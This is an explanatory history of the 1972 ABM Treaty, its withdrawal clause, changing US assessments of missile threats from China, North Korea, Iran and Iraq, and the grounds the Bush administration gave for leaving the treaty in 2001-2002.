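# The 2002 US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and third-party threats as grounds for exit

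## What did the ABM Treaty forbid, and how could a party leave it?

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and it entered into force that October. Each government gave up trying to shield its whole country from the other's missiles. The treaty had no end date, but one article, the withdrawal clause, set out when and how a party could leave. The United States invoked the clause in December 2001 and left on June 13, 2002. Some writers on AI policy have since used the treaty as a model for an agreement under which rival states would leave their AI data centers open to attack.

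### Missiles, warheads and interceptors

A ballistic missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes of flight. The warhead, which carries the nuclear explosive, then coasts along an arc through space and falls back through the atmosphere onto its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range above 5,500 km. Some ICBMs carry several warheads, each aimed at a different place, so a defender may have to intercept many warheads from a single launch.

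An interceptor is a missile that destroys an incoming warhead in space or on its way down. It depends on radars that can find the warhead and compute its path within minutes. The top-secret *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of late 1966 describes Nike-X, the American design at the time. Nike-X had two interceptors, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan, which was still being designed, would have a range of more than 400 nautical miles and destroy warheads in space with X-rays. Sprint could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds and would intercept warheads that Spartan missed.

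The system used both Spartan and Sprint because of decoys. In space a light decoy travels just as a heavy warhead does, so Spartan might intercept a decoy instead. Air resistance strips the decoys away, but by then the warhead is so close that a Sprint battery can protect only its surrounding area. An attacker could also blind the defender's radars with a nuclear explosion high above the country, an effect known as blackout, and McNamara admitted that nobody knew how many explosions that would take. These doubts never went away. In *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, a history of the system that grew out of Nike-X, Graham Spinardi (2010) found that the parts did well in tests, but few people thought the tests resembled a large nuclear attack.

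### Why two rivals agreed to stay open to attack

American strategy in the 1960s rested on assured destruction, which McNamara defined in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. When both rivals have that ability and neither can take it from the other, they are mutually vulnerable, and neither can start a nuclear war without being ruined by it.

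A missile defense disturbs this even if it is far too weak to stop a full attack. Suppose the side with the defense strikes first and destroys most of the other's missiles in their silos. Its defense may then be able to stop the missiles the other side has left to fire back, so it can hope to start a war and survive it. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its missiles, and to build more of them in calmer times.

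McNamara quantified the argument by estimating how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976 under two versions of Nike-X, one with Sprint batteries around 25 cities and one with batteries around 50. The table gives his estimates in millions of deaths. "Buildup" means that the Soviet Union responds to the American defense with new mobile ICBMs, 200 against the lighter version and 650 against the heavier.

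| US defense | Soviets strike first, no buildup | Soviets strike first, after buildup | US strikes first, no buildup | US strikes first, after buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 cities, $9.9 billion | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 cities, $19.4 billion | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

The most important column for Moscow assumes that the United States strikes first and the Soviet Union has not reacted to the American defense. In that case, the heavier defense cuts American deaths from 80 million to 5 million, and a Soviet planner reading that figure would conclude that his country could no longer deter an attack. McNamara thought it virtually certain that the Soviets would respond, which would eliminate nearly all the benefit.

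McNamara qualified his case, warning that the estimates were highly sensitive to small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack. They also assumed that the defenses would work well. The relative costs depended on how much damage the Soviets thought they had to be able to inflict. If the prospect of 22 million American deaths was enough, they could offset four dollars of American defense with one dollar of missiles. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar. So offense was cheaper than defense, as is commonly claimed, only for a rival content with a fairly modest threat. McNamara's argument rested mainly on his belief that Moscow would spend whatever was necessary.

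The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at first rejected this reasoning. According to a British record of a 1967 conversation, held by the National Security Archive (1967), he asked whether a country that relied on offensive systems or one that relied on defensive systems did more for peace. When he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, he said that offensive weapons caused far more tension than defenses and that he would discuss the two only together, according to the State Department official Benjamin Read in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. The objection is natural, since defenses alone kill nobody, but Kosygin was describing a country that built defenses without developing its offensive weapons, and neither superpower fit that description.

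Soviet views then changed. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified records, shows that by January 1970 the chief Soviet negotiator worried that missile defenses were destabilizing. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had told the president that a ban on defenses was "probably not in our interest", because it would strengthen Soviet retaliation after an American first strike. He wondered whether a president facing that retaliation would hold firm in a crisis. Like McNamara, Kissinger thought defenses made a first strike more thinkable, but he saw some advantage in that. Three years later he defended the treaty to Congress on the ground that limits on defense reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles.

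### The Chinese threat in the 1960s

China was also building nuclear missiles, but it took no part in these talks. It was a third party, meaning a state that is not bound by an agreement but whose conduct affects the states that are. McNamara opposed a heavy defense against the Soviet Union, but in the same 1966 memorandum he recommended a limited defense that could stop a small attacker but not a major power. He estimated that for about $4 billion, the United States could cut its deaths from 5 million to none in an attack by 25 Chinese missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million in an attack by 75. Johnson's government announced such a system, Sentinel, in September 1967. Nixon replaced it in 1969 with Safeguard, a plan for twelve sites that would guard American missile silos and, as Spinardi recounts, protect the population against a light Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

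The United States therefore knew of a third-party threat when it agreed in 1972 to give up a limited nationwide defense. By early 1971, Burr writes, two of Kissinger's aides shared their superiors' view that a deal with Moscow mattered more than defense against a future Chinese force. The United States gave up less than it might appear, because Congress had little enthusiasm for funding the full system and the Pentagon conceded in its own review that advances in Chinese technology could make defending the population very difficult.

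### What the treaty forbade

The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) gives the full text of the treaty's sixteen articles. Article I contains the central promise that neither party will deploy an ABM system to defend its national territory or provide a "base" for one. The ban on a base addressed preparation, because a country that already had the right radars could add interceptors quickly and achieve what arms controllers call breakout, a move out of agreed limits to gain a decisive lead before rivals can react. Secretary of State William Rogers explained in his letter sending the treaty to Nixon, which the Department of State issued in June 1972, that this ban covered even radars built for other purposes if they could support a nationwide defense.

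Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". This covers any system that can do so, regardless of whose missiles it is meant to stop. A nationwide defense against a handful of Chinese missiles was therefore as illegal as one against the whole Soviet arsenal.

Article III allowed each party two sites as exceptions, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each site could have at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, within a radius of 150 km. The parties also agreed that each would keep the centers of its two sites at least 1,300 km apart, so that the sites could not merge into a regional defense. The Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow. The United States was building one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and had to abandon another it had begun in Montana.

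Neither country much wanted its second site, and in July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol limiting each to one. The Soviet Union kept its site defending Moscow, the United States kept its site defending missile silos near Grand Forks, and each could switch once to the other kind of site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty* (1974) gives May 24, 1976 as the date the protocol took effect. The American site had already closed by then. The Army had declared its Safeguard system there fully operational in September 1975, but Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down, and it left service in February 1976.

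Several other articles kept the parties from getting around the limits. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article VI barred the parties from upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down strategic warheads. It also required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where it would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. Article IX barred both sides from transferring ABM systems to other states or deploying them abroad.

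Each side checked the other's compliance without inspectors, using "national technical means", which in practice meant satellites and other intelligence equipment. Article XII forbade either side to interfere with those means or hide things from them. Satellites suited the task because large fixed radars and launch sites are hard to conceal from above. A Standing Consultative Commission, with members from both governments, took up ambiguous cases, so that one side could raise something its satellites had seen and the other could explain it.

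The commission also had to consider "possible changes in the strategic situation" that affected the treaty. Either party could propose amendments at any time, and the two had to review the treaty together every five years. A government worried about a new missile power could therefore raise the matter without leaving the treaty, but it could not amend the terms without the other party's consent.

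### Article XV, step by step

A party could leave without anyone's consent. Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration but grants each party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", the right to withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests".

The words "if it decides" let the party that wants to leave judge whether the conditions are met, and the treaty provides no court or arbitrator to overrule it. The other conditions limit the arguments a government can reasonably make more than they limit its actions. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, defense against strategic missiles, so a trade dispute would not qualify. They must also be extraordinary, and the wording "have jeopardized" suggests a danger that already exists rather than a future one. But the treaty does not define "supreme interests".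 In December 2001 Senator Joseph Biden doubted that the threats the government was citing met the test. He also doubted that this argument could stop the president, as Wade Boese reported in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*.

A party withdraws by giving the other six months' notice, including a statement of the extraordinary events that it "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests". It does not have to prove its reasons. The treaty's limits stay in force during the six months, which gives the other party time to object, bargain or prepare, though the withdrawal article does not require either party to negotiate.

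Article XV does not require the danger to come from the other party. A government could cite the other party's cheating, but it could also cite the missiles of a country outside the treaty, provided they had some connection with missile defense. It is hard to tell from the wording whether the drafters intended this, but they knew about China's missile program and did not exclude it.

The only ground for withdrawal that the Americans spelled out in advance concerned the Soviet Union. Alongside the treaty, the two governments signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes as a holding action while talks continued. On May 9, 1972, Gerard Smith, the head of the US delegation, warned on the record that if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive arms within five years, American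 supreme interests could be in jeopardy, and that would be a basis for leaving the treaty (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972).

The Soviet Union did not endorse this unilateral statement. It stretched the clause before the treaty was signed by treating the absence of an agreement as an extraordinary event. The five years ended in 1977 without the fuller limits, but the United States stayed in the treaty. When it gave notice in 2001, the diplomatic note in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* cited the weapons programs of "state and non-state entities" and described relations with Russia as cooperative.

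## How did missiles in smaller states become a case against the treaty?

Before the ABM Treaty existed, American officials were already citing a missile threat from China as a reason to build a national missile defense. In the 1990s they made the same argument about North Korea, Iran and Iraq, but by then the treaty prohibited such a defense.

### A thin shield against China

McNamara announced the Sentinel system on September 18, 1967, in a speech to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco. He spent nearly three-quarters of the speech on the balance with the Soviet Union, according to *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967), and repeated his case against a heavy defense. He then proposed a light one against China, which he expected to have missiles able to reach the United States by the mid-1970s. He said it would be "insane and suicidal"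 for China to use them, but "one can conceive conditions under which China might miscalculate" (quoted in TIME's *Defense The Missing Card*, September 1967). McNamara trusted deterrence to hold against Moscow but wanted additional protection against Beijing, and he thought a thin defense could provide it without threatening the Soviet deterrent.

The president's own adviser, Walt Rostow, was less worried. In his August *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow (1967) wrote that China talked aggressively but had been extremely cautious in military operations, and that there was "no reason for panic". He also reminded Johnson that the system, though meant as a defense against China, could protect American missile silos against a Soviet attack "to a significant degree".

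The thin system drew objections that all came back thirty years later. Some critics told TIME that China was "just an excuse" and that the real targets were the Russians and the administration's opponents at home. Simon Ramo, a former chief scientist of the Air Force's ICBM program, said an enemy could bypass the system by smuggling nuclear weapons into the country. Senator William Fulbright predicted that the system would "be thick before long", and McNamara himself expected "strong pressure" to expand it, which he urged the country to resist.

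The forecast date was also too early. Joseph Cirincione (2000), a missile analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Senate that China deployed its first ICBM in 1981. By then the United States had long since given up the shield in exchange for Soviet limits.

### Limited strikes after the Cold War

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program to develop a shield against a full Soviet attack. By 1991 such an attack looked unlikely, but Iraq was firing Scuds, Soviet-designed short-range missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. On January 29, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told Congress that he had redirected the program toward protection from limited strikes, "whatever their source".

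The new plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, was meant to defend against up to 200 warheads, whether a smaller state fired them or a Soviet commander did so by accident or without orders. It called for about 1,000 small interceptors in orbit and 750 on the ground in the United States. The treaty banned interceptors in orbit and allowed only 100 on the ground.

No Scud could have come near the United States, so the Gulf War supported the plan only by extrapolation. James Woolsey, a former CIA director whose testimony is collected in the U.S. Congress' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996), thought the attacks on Tel Aviv and Riyadh gave an insight into the future of international relations, in which hostile states would use missiles for "blackmail, terror, and to drive wedges" between the United States and its allies.

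Bush did not propose to leave the treaty. In the Missile Defense Act of 1991, Congress told the Pentagon to aim for a single site that complied with the treaty, and urged the president to negotiate for more. The Russian government was briefly receptive. President Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint global defense in January 1992, and the two governments held talks that year. Bill Clinton, who took office in 1993, withdrew the American proposals to amend the treaty and moved money from national defense to theater defenses, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles.

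### A speed limit for regional defenses

The ABM Treaty did not define the boundary between regional and strategic missiles, and theater defenses made that omission a problem. An interceptor that could stop a North Korean missile aimed at Japan might also have some chance of stopping a slower strategic warhead.

After four years of talks, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreements on demarcation in New York on September 26, 1997. The agreements set the boundary mostly by limiting the targets each side could use in tests. Longer-range missiles have to fly faster, so a party that never tests against fast targets cannot be confident of stopping an ICBM warhead, which arrives at about 7 km per second.

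- For interceptors with a top speed of 3 km per second or less, a system complied with the treaty if nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 km per second or with a range above 3,500 km.
- For faster interceptors the same limits on targets applied, but they did not guarantee compliance. Each government had to judge its own system against the treaty. The parties also banned space-based interceptors for theater defense.

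These agreements settled part of the third-party problem without requiring the United States to leave the treaty. Under them, it could defend Seoul, Tokyo or Riyadh against almost any missile that North Korea, Iran or Iraq then had. It still could not defend its own territory against a longer-range missile from the same countries. The agreements never took effect because Clinton did not send them to the Senate, which was likely to reject them.

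### Three forecasts, three yardsticks

US intelligence agencies' forecasts of whether such longer-range missiles were coming changed sharply between 1995 and 1999. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), a National Intelligence Estimate that spoke for all the agencies, judged that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada by 2010. The analysts expected flight tests alone to give at least five years' warning before deployment. They looked at 18 countries but did not try to allow for different political or economic futures, as they acknowledged in a scope note included in the CIA's 2024 release.

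Republicans in Congress had just passed a defense bill directing the Pentagon to deploy a national missile defense by 2003, and Clinton vetoed it that December, according to Representative Floyd Spence's *Memorandum on the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1996). Some members of Congress alleged that analysts had played down the threat to suit the White House.

Two reviews followed. GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), by Congress's auditors, found that the analysts had stated their main judgment with complete certainty, which their own caveats did not support, and had failed to identify critical assumptions, such as that no country would sell an ICBM. The second review came from an independent panel under Robert Gates, who had run the CIA for the elder Bush. Its report, the CIA's *Missile Threats* (1996), cleared the analysts of political bias but called the estimate "politically naive" and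 its neglect of Alaska and Hawaii "foolish from every possible perspective". The panel also wanted more attention to shorter-range missiles launched from ships. Yet it thought the technical case for the main conclusion was even stronger than the analysts had made it, and considered a homegrown ICBM threat from the developing world unlikely before 2010. China, with far greater resources than North Korea, had needed more than 20 years to develop one of its long-range missiles.

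Congress had meanwhile ordered another assessment from outside the agencies. The leaders of both parties nominated the nine commissioners, and Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense, served as chairman. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998), issued on July 15, describes their task as assessing "the nature and magnitude" of the missile threat. They unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know of the decision for several of those years.

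The Rumsfeld Commission reached its conclusions by reversing the usual method of intelligence analysts, who normally started from what they could establish about a program and projected forward. The commission started from a working ICBM and asked what a determined government still needed to build one, counting foreign help and secret work as likely. It acknowledged that this meant extrapolating beyond what the hard evidence "unequivocally supports", but pointed out that assessments based only on known facts had lagged behind actual programs by two to eight years. North Korea, for example, had deployed its No Dong missile after what was believed to be a single successful test, when American analysts had expected a series of tests.

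That was a fair criticism of the old method, but the new one produced a forecast without a date. A reader who did not know whether Iran had decided to build an ICBM could not tell whether the five years would end in 1999 or 2010, or ever begin. The summary also uses the five-year estimate for two different milestones, the ability to do major damage in its conclusions and a first flight in a later passage. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise* later called the main warning "spectacularly wrong", a verdict that depends on what the three countries later built. The commission did not recommend a missile defense, since responses to the threat were outside its mandate. One commissioner, the physicist Richard Garwin, soon objected to people citing the report as an argument for one.

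### What Taepodong-1 showed

North Korea launched a Taepodong-1 over Japan on August 31, 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported. The rocket had a third stage and carried a small satellite, which it failed to put into orbit. Many in Washington took the launch as proof that Rumsfeld was right.

The agencies assessed the launch a year later in the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), the public summary of a new estimate. North Korea had shown that it could separate a rocket's stages in flight, which any ICBM requires. It had also surprised American intelligence, which had not known about the third stage before the launch.

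But the third stage failed while its engine was burning, and the rocket carried nothing designed to survive re-entry. Unlike a satellite, a warhead has to withstand the heat and stress of falling back through the atmosphere at several kilometers per second. The analysts calculated that if North Korea turned the Taepodong-1 into an ICBM, the structure needed to protect the warhead would take up about two-thirds of the payload. The remaining capacity was probably too small for an early nuclear weapon, though it could hold a chemical or biological one, and the missile would be too inaccurate to have much chance of hitting even a large city. They thought North Korea was more likely to arm the larger Taepodong-2, which had not flown.

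In 1994 American analysts had expected both Taepodong missiles to fly years earlier than the first of them did. The launch showed that they had been roughly right about when North Korea would demonstrate a booster with intercontinental range, but wrong about which rocket it would be.

### The 1999 Estimate and the word "could"

After the launch, the agencies changed how they measured the threat, adopting some of the commission's recommendations. The table compares their 1999 forecast with the previous two.

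| | 1995 Estimate | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | 1999 Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will new long-range missiles threaten North America by 2010? | How large is the existing and emerging missile threat to the 50 states? | How could countries acquire an ICBM by 2015, and how likely is each route? |
| Standard | What a country will probably deploy | What a country could do after deciding to | What a country could test, with separate judgments of what was likely |
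| North Korea | ICBM unlikely; Taepodong-2 might reach parts of Alaska and Hawaii | About 5 years from a decision | Could test Taepodong-2 at any time, probably in 1999 |
| Iran | Not before 2010 | About 5 years from a decision | Could test in the late 2000s with Russian help; analysts split on whether a test was likely even by 2015 |
| Iraq | At least 15 years, if sanctions and inspections ended | 10 years from a decision | Could test in the late 2000s with foreign help; analysts split on whether a test was likely by 2015 |

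The main judgment was that by 2015 Russia, China and North Korea would "most likely" threaten the United States with ICBMs. Iran would "probably" do so as well, and Iraq might. Some of the analysts involved objected that so much attention to what countries "could" develop gave too much credence to implausible developments.

Cirincione attributed almost all the difference from earlier estimates to three changes in standards. Analysts now counted missiles that could reach any of the 50 states, which reduced the range a missile needed by some 5,000 km. They dated the threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, which earlier estimates had put five years later. They also assessed what a country could do instead of what it was likely to do. In his view, Third World missile programs had made only incremental progress.

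Two of those changes are easy to defend. A threat to Alaska or Hawaii is a threat to Americans, as the Gates panel had more or less pointed out, and judging by the No Dong, a government may need only one tested missile to frighten Washington. Cirincione had a counterexample in India's Agni, which first flew years before his testimony and had still not entered production. The use of "could" is harder to justify for Iran and Iraq, where the analysts could not agree on what was likely. It matters less for North Korea, since they expected that threat. But Cirincione was right that a reader comparing the 1995 and 1999 estimates would see a leap in missile technology, when the difference came mostly from a change in how the threat was measured.

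Cirincione also criticized the analysts for projecting missile programs without allowing for significant political change. Within days of the summary's release in September 1999, Clinton agreed to ease sanctions in return for a North Korean pledge to stop testing long-range missiles. Without North Korea, Cirincione said, very little of the forecast would be left.

The 1999 Estimate also changed the reason for wanting a defense. McNamara had worried that China might fire its missiles through misjudgment. The Estimate predicted that the new missile states would value their missiles mainly for "deterrence and coercive diplomacy", and would know that using them would bring devastating consequences. A few missiles might make an American president hesitate before defending South Korea or Kuwait. William Cohen, Clinton's secretary of defense, said that the United States did not want to be in a position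 where someone could "blackmail us with this kind of capability", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The North Korean Missile Threat* reported. On this argument, a defense is valuable even if nobody attacks, because it keeps the United States free to intervene abroad, which was unlikely to reassure Moscow or Beijing.

The same analysts gave reasons to doubt that a missile defense would protect against the threat. A ship, truck or aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon more cheaply and reliably than an untested ICBM and would avoid the defense, much as Ramo had said in 1967. The analysts also thought North Korea, Iran and Iraq could have simple decoys and other countermeasures ready by the time they tested their missiles.

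### Clinton tries to amend the treaty

Before the new estimate appeared, Congress had already made it national policy to deploy a defense against limited missile attack as soon as technologically possible, as Senator Thad Cochran recalled in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Ballistic Missile Threats to the United States* (2000). It did so in the National Missile Defense Act, which Clinton signed in July 1999. The Senate had passed its version by 97 votes to 3. The act did not mention the ABM Treaty, but it committed the country to seeking further negotiated cuts in Russian nuclear forces. Clinton took that commitment as allowing him to weigh arms control before deciding whether to deploy. He said he would base the decision on the threat, the cost, the state of the technology and the effect on overall security, including arms control.

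President Clinton's plan called for 100 interceptors in Alaska and a new radar on Shemya, an island near the western end of the Aleutians. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors, but only to defend the national capital or a field of ICBM silos, and Alaska had neither. The radar would also be farther from the interceptors than the treaty allowed, and the plan was meant to cover all 50 states, although the treaty banned nationwide defenses.

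In January 2000 American negotiators gave Russia a draft protocol that would permit the Alaskan site. They argued that Russia had nothing to fear from it, and the size of Russia's arsenal supported their argument. The 1999 Estimate put it at about 1,000 strategic missiles carrying 4,500 warheads. Talking points that leaked that spring assured the Russians that even a much reduced force could easily get through the defense.

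The Russians were concerned about the longer term. Cirincione expected their force to fall below 2,000 warheads by 2010, perhaps to several hundred, because Russia could not afford more. By then the United States would have built the radars, the "base" that Article I prohibited, and could add interceptors later. After an American first strike, that defense would face only the surviving Russian missiles.

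China had a more immediate problem because it had only about 20 ICBMs that could reach the United States. A defense sized for North Korea was therefore large enough, at least on paper, to threaten the Chinese deterrent. China was not a party to the treaty and had no say in the amendment, but Cirincione warned that it might respond by building more missiles.

In June 2000, Clinton met in Moscow with Vladimir Putin, who had become Russia's president that spring. They signed a joint statement that acknowledged a growing danger from the spread of missiles, but Putin would not change the treaty in response. He proposed cooperation on defenses against shorter-range missiles instead. In April, the Russian parliament had approved START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, on condition that the United States ratify the 1997 demarcation agreements.

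Even if Russia had agreed to an amendment, it might have failed in the Senate, which had to consent to it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had announced that any revised ABM treaty Clinton negotiated would be dead on arrival. Clinton was trying to save the treaty by loosening it, but Helms wanted no treaty at all, and the strongest supporters of missile defense had no interest in helping Clinton keep it.

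Failed tests gave Clinton a reason to postpone the decision on deployment. A test interceptor hit its target in October 1999, but the next two missed, in January and July 2000. In a speech at Georgetown University on September 1, Clinton said that the missile threat was real but that he did not have enough confidence in the system to start deploying it. More time would also allow further talks with Russia and American allies. He left the decision to the next president. George W. Bush, the Republican candidate, had already said he would offer Russia amendments to the treaty and, if it refused them, give notice and withdraw.

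## What reasons did the United States give for leaving?

George W. Bush set out his case against the treaty on May 1, 2001, just over three months after taking office. In his *Remarks at the National Defense University* (2001), he described the treaty as the product of a rivalry that had ended. He said the most urgent threat now came from a small number of missiles in the hands of "some of the world's least responsible states".

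Bush argued that these states wanted weapons of mass destruction to intimidate their neighbors and to keep the United States from helping its allies. He asked his audience to imagine the Gulf War if Saddam Hussein had been able to "blackmail with nuclear weapons". The 1999 Estimate had made much the same point about coercion. Bush did not predict that these states would attack without provocation. He named no hostile leader other than Saddam Hussein and did not mention North Korea, Iran or terrorist groups.

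Bush also did not announce a withdrawal. He wanted to "replace" the treaty with a new framework that might one day let the United States and Russia cooperate on a joint defense, and he promised real consultations. But the options he described included interceptors at sea and on aircraft, which Article V banned. Clinton had asked Russia to permit one site in Alaska, while an amendment broad enough for Bush's plans would have left little of the treaty in place.

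### From the talks to the notice

Bush and Putin met four times that year, and in July they agreed to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. Putin said afterwards that he had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only ways to leave it jointly. Boese reported that Donald Rumsfeld, by then Bush's secretary of defense, said the United States had made a number of proposals but acknowledged that the two sides had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a basis for withdrawing together. As a candidate, Bush had promised to offer Russia amendments. At a press conference published as the Arms Control Association's *ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, the association's director, Daryl Kimball, complained that Bush's officials had refused even to consider any.

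Ari Fleischer, the president's press secretary, gave the official explanation in the White House's *Transcript* (2001) of his December 13 briefing. He said the Pentagon could not give Russia a list of its tests in advance because the results of the first seven might change the eighth. Even under an amended treaty, he added, lawyers would have argued over whether each test complied, and Bush preferred to "proceed with clarity". These objections concern the treaty's inconvenience rather than a danger from anyone, and the State Department left them out of the formal notice.

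After al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington on September 11, 2001, Russia helped the American campaign in Afghanistan. When Putin visited Washington on November 13, he and Bush issued a joint statement that listed terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the threats to both countries. Their only agreement on the ABM Treaty was to keep discussing it.

Bush called Putin on December 7 to tell him the notice was coming. Kellerhals reports in *U.S. Will Withdraw From 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the American ambassador, Alexander Vershbow, delivered it to the Russian government on December 13 at 4:30 a.m. Washington time. Bush announced the withdrawal in the White House Rose Garden later that morning.

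### The note, clause by clause

In the short note, which the Arms Control Association reprinted, the State Department cited the right to withdraw, then acknowledged that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991 and called the new relationship with Russia "cooperative rather than adversarial". A friendlier Russia does not endanger American interests, so this clause is not a ground for leaving. Its purpose was presumably to reassure Moscow. It also meant that the United States was not accusing Russia of cheating or of any other hostile act.

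The first ground appears in the next clause, which concerns "state and non-state entities" that had acquired weapons of mass destruction since 1972 or were trying to. Such weapons include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, however they are delivered, so a missile defense would be useless against many of them.

The State Department then asserted that some of these entities were prepared to use such weapons against the United States, and that this "has recently been demonstrated". The drafters almost certainly meant September 11, although they did not name it. The hijackers had used airliners, not nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The attack demonstrated a willingness to kill thousands of Americans, and the drafters inferred that people with that willingness would use worse weapons if they had them. The inference is reasonable for al-Qaeda, but the note does not identify anyone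 else to whom it applies.

Missiles appear only in the next sentence, which begins "Moreover" and refers to "a number of states" that were developing them, including long-range ones. This is the only sentence that directly connects the threat to the subject of the treaty. In it, the drafters no longer mentioned non-state entities and did not claim that terrorists were building or buying missiles.

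The State Department concluded from these "events" that the United States must develop, test and deploy missile defenses for its national territory, its forces abroad, and its friends and allies. Article I had banned such a defense of national territory. The conclusion was also much broader than the threat, because it put no limit on the size of the defense. Secretary of State Colin Powell did put a limit on it when he spoke with reporters the same day. The Acronym Institute's collection of statements, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13*, quotes him describing the target as rogue states that might come up with "a couple of missiles". Fleischer also spoke of launches of one or two missiles, and assured China that the system was not aimed at it. Officials in Moscow and Beijing could take some reassurance from these remarks, but the remarks did not bind the United States.

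The note names no country. Rumsfeld had been more specific in an interview earlier in 2001, published by the State Department's International Information Programs. He called "rogue states" an imperfect phrase but said the category certainly included North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Libya. The State Department may have left the names out of the note out of tact. As a result, the formal case contained no missile, date or government whose details Russia could dispute, and a deal with North Korea or a new government in Iraq would not clearly have removed the grounds for withdrawal.

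### What Bush added in the Rose Garden

Bush's spoken case differed from the note, and both differed from what he had argued in May.

| | Speech, May 1 | Diplomatic note, December 13 | Rose Garden remarks, December 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Irresponsible states with a few missiles | States and non-state entities with weapons of mass destruction; states developing missiles | Terrorists and rogue states |
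| September 11 | Still to come | Alluded to | Named, as proof that the main threats had changed |
| Terrorists with missiles | No mention | No claim | Terrorists and some of their supporters want them |
| Who is named | Saddam Hussein | Nobody | Al-Qaeda, as the enemy in Afghanistan |
| American aim | A new framework with Russia | Defense of territory, forces and allies | Freedom to develop effective defenses |

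In his *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), Bush said that terrorists and some of those who supported them sought the ability to strike "our doorstep via missile". He offered no evidence for this. Fleischer was more cautious, speaking of what might happen if terrorists were to "get their hands on" ballistic missiles. According to DVIDS, a US military news service, Rumsfeld complained that the treaty did not account for weapons of mass destruction reaching "rogue states and nonstate entities". That is true, but the treaty did not deal with most such weapons at all.

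Three months after September 11, the terrorist argument was probably the most persuasive to the American public, but it was the weakest technically. A group hiding from the US military would have trouble keeping a missile as large as an ICBM, or the launch site and trained crew it needs. According to the Arms Control Association, Senator Jack Reed said that terrorists were more likely to attack with planes or ships. American intelligence analysts had made a similar point in 1999 about cheaper ways for states to deliver a weapon.

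Bush nevertheless cited September 11 and the danger from terrorists and rogue states again when the six-month notice period ended on June 13, 2002. In his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002), he said the task now was to deploy defenses against "limited missile attacks".

### Did these grounds satisfy Article XV?

Article XV allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. September 11 was an extraordinary event that had already done harm, but it had little connection to the treaty's subject, which was defense against strategic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) pointed out that the treaty did not bar either country from building defenses against aircraft, provided they could not also stop strategic missiles. The United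 States could therefore have protected itself against another hijacked airliner without leaving the treaty.

The spread of missiles, by contrast, clearly concerned missile defense, but it was gradual, and most of the threat to American cities still lay in the future. In December 2001, North Korea, Iran and Iraq had not yet flown an ICBM, and in 1999 American analysts had disagreed about whether Iran or Iraq was likely to test one by 2015. Senators Carl Levin and Joseph Biden pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to American security. Putin found the rationale "unconvincing" for a similar reason.

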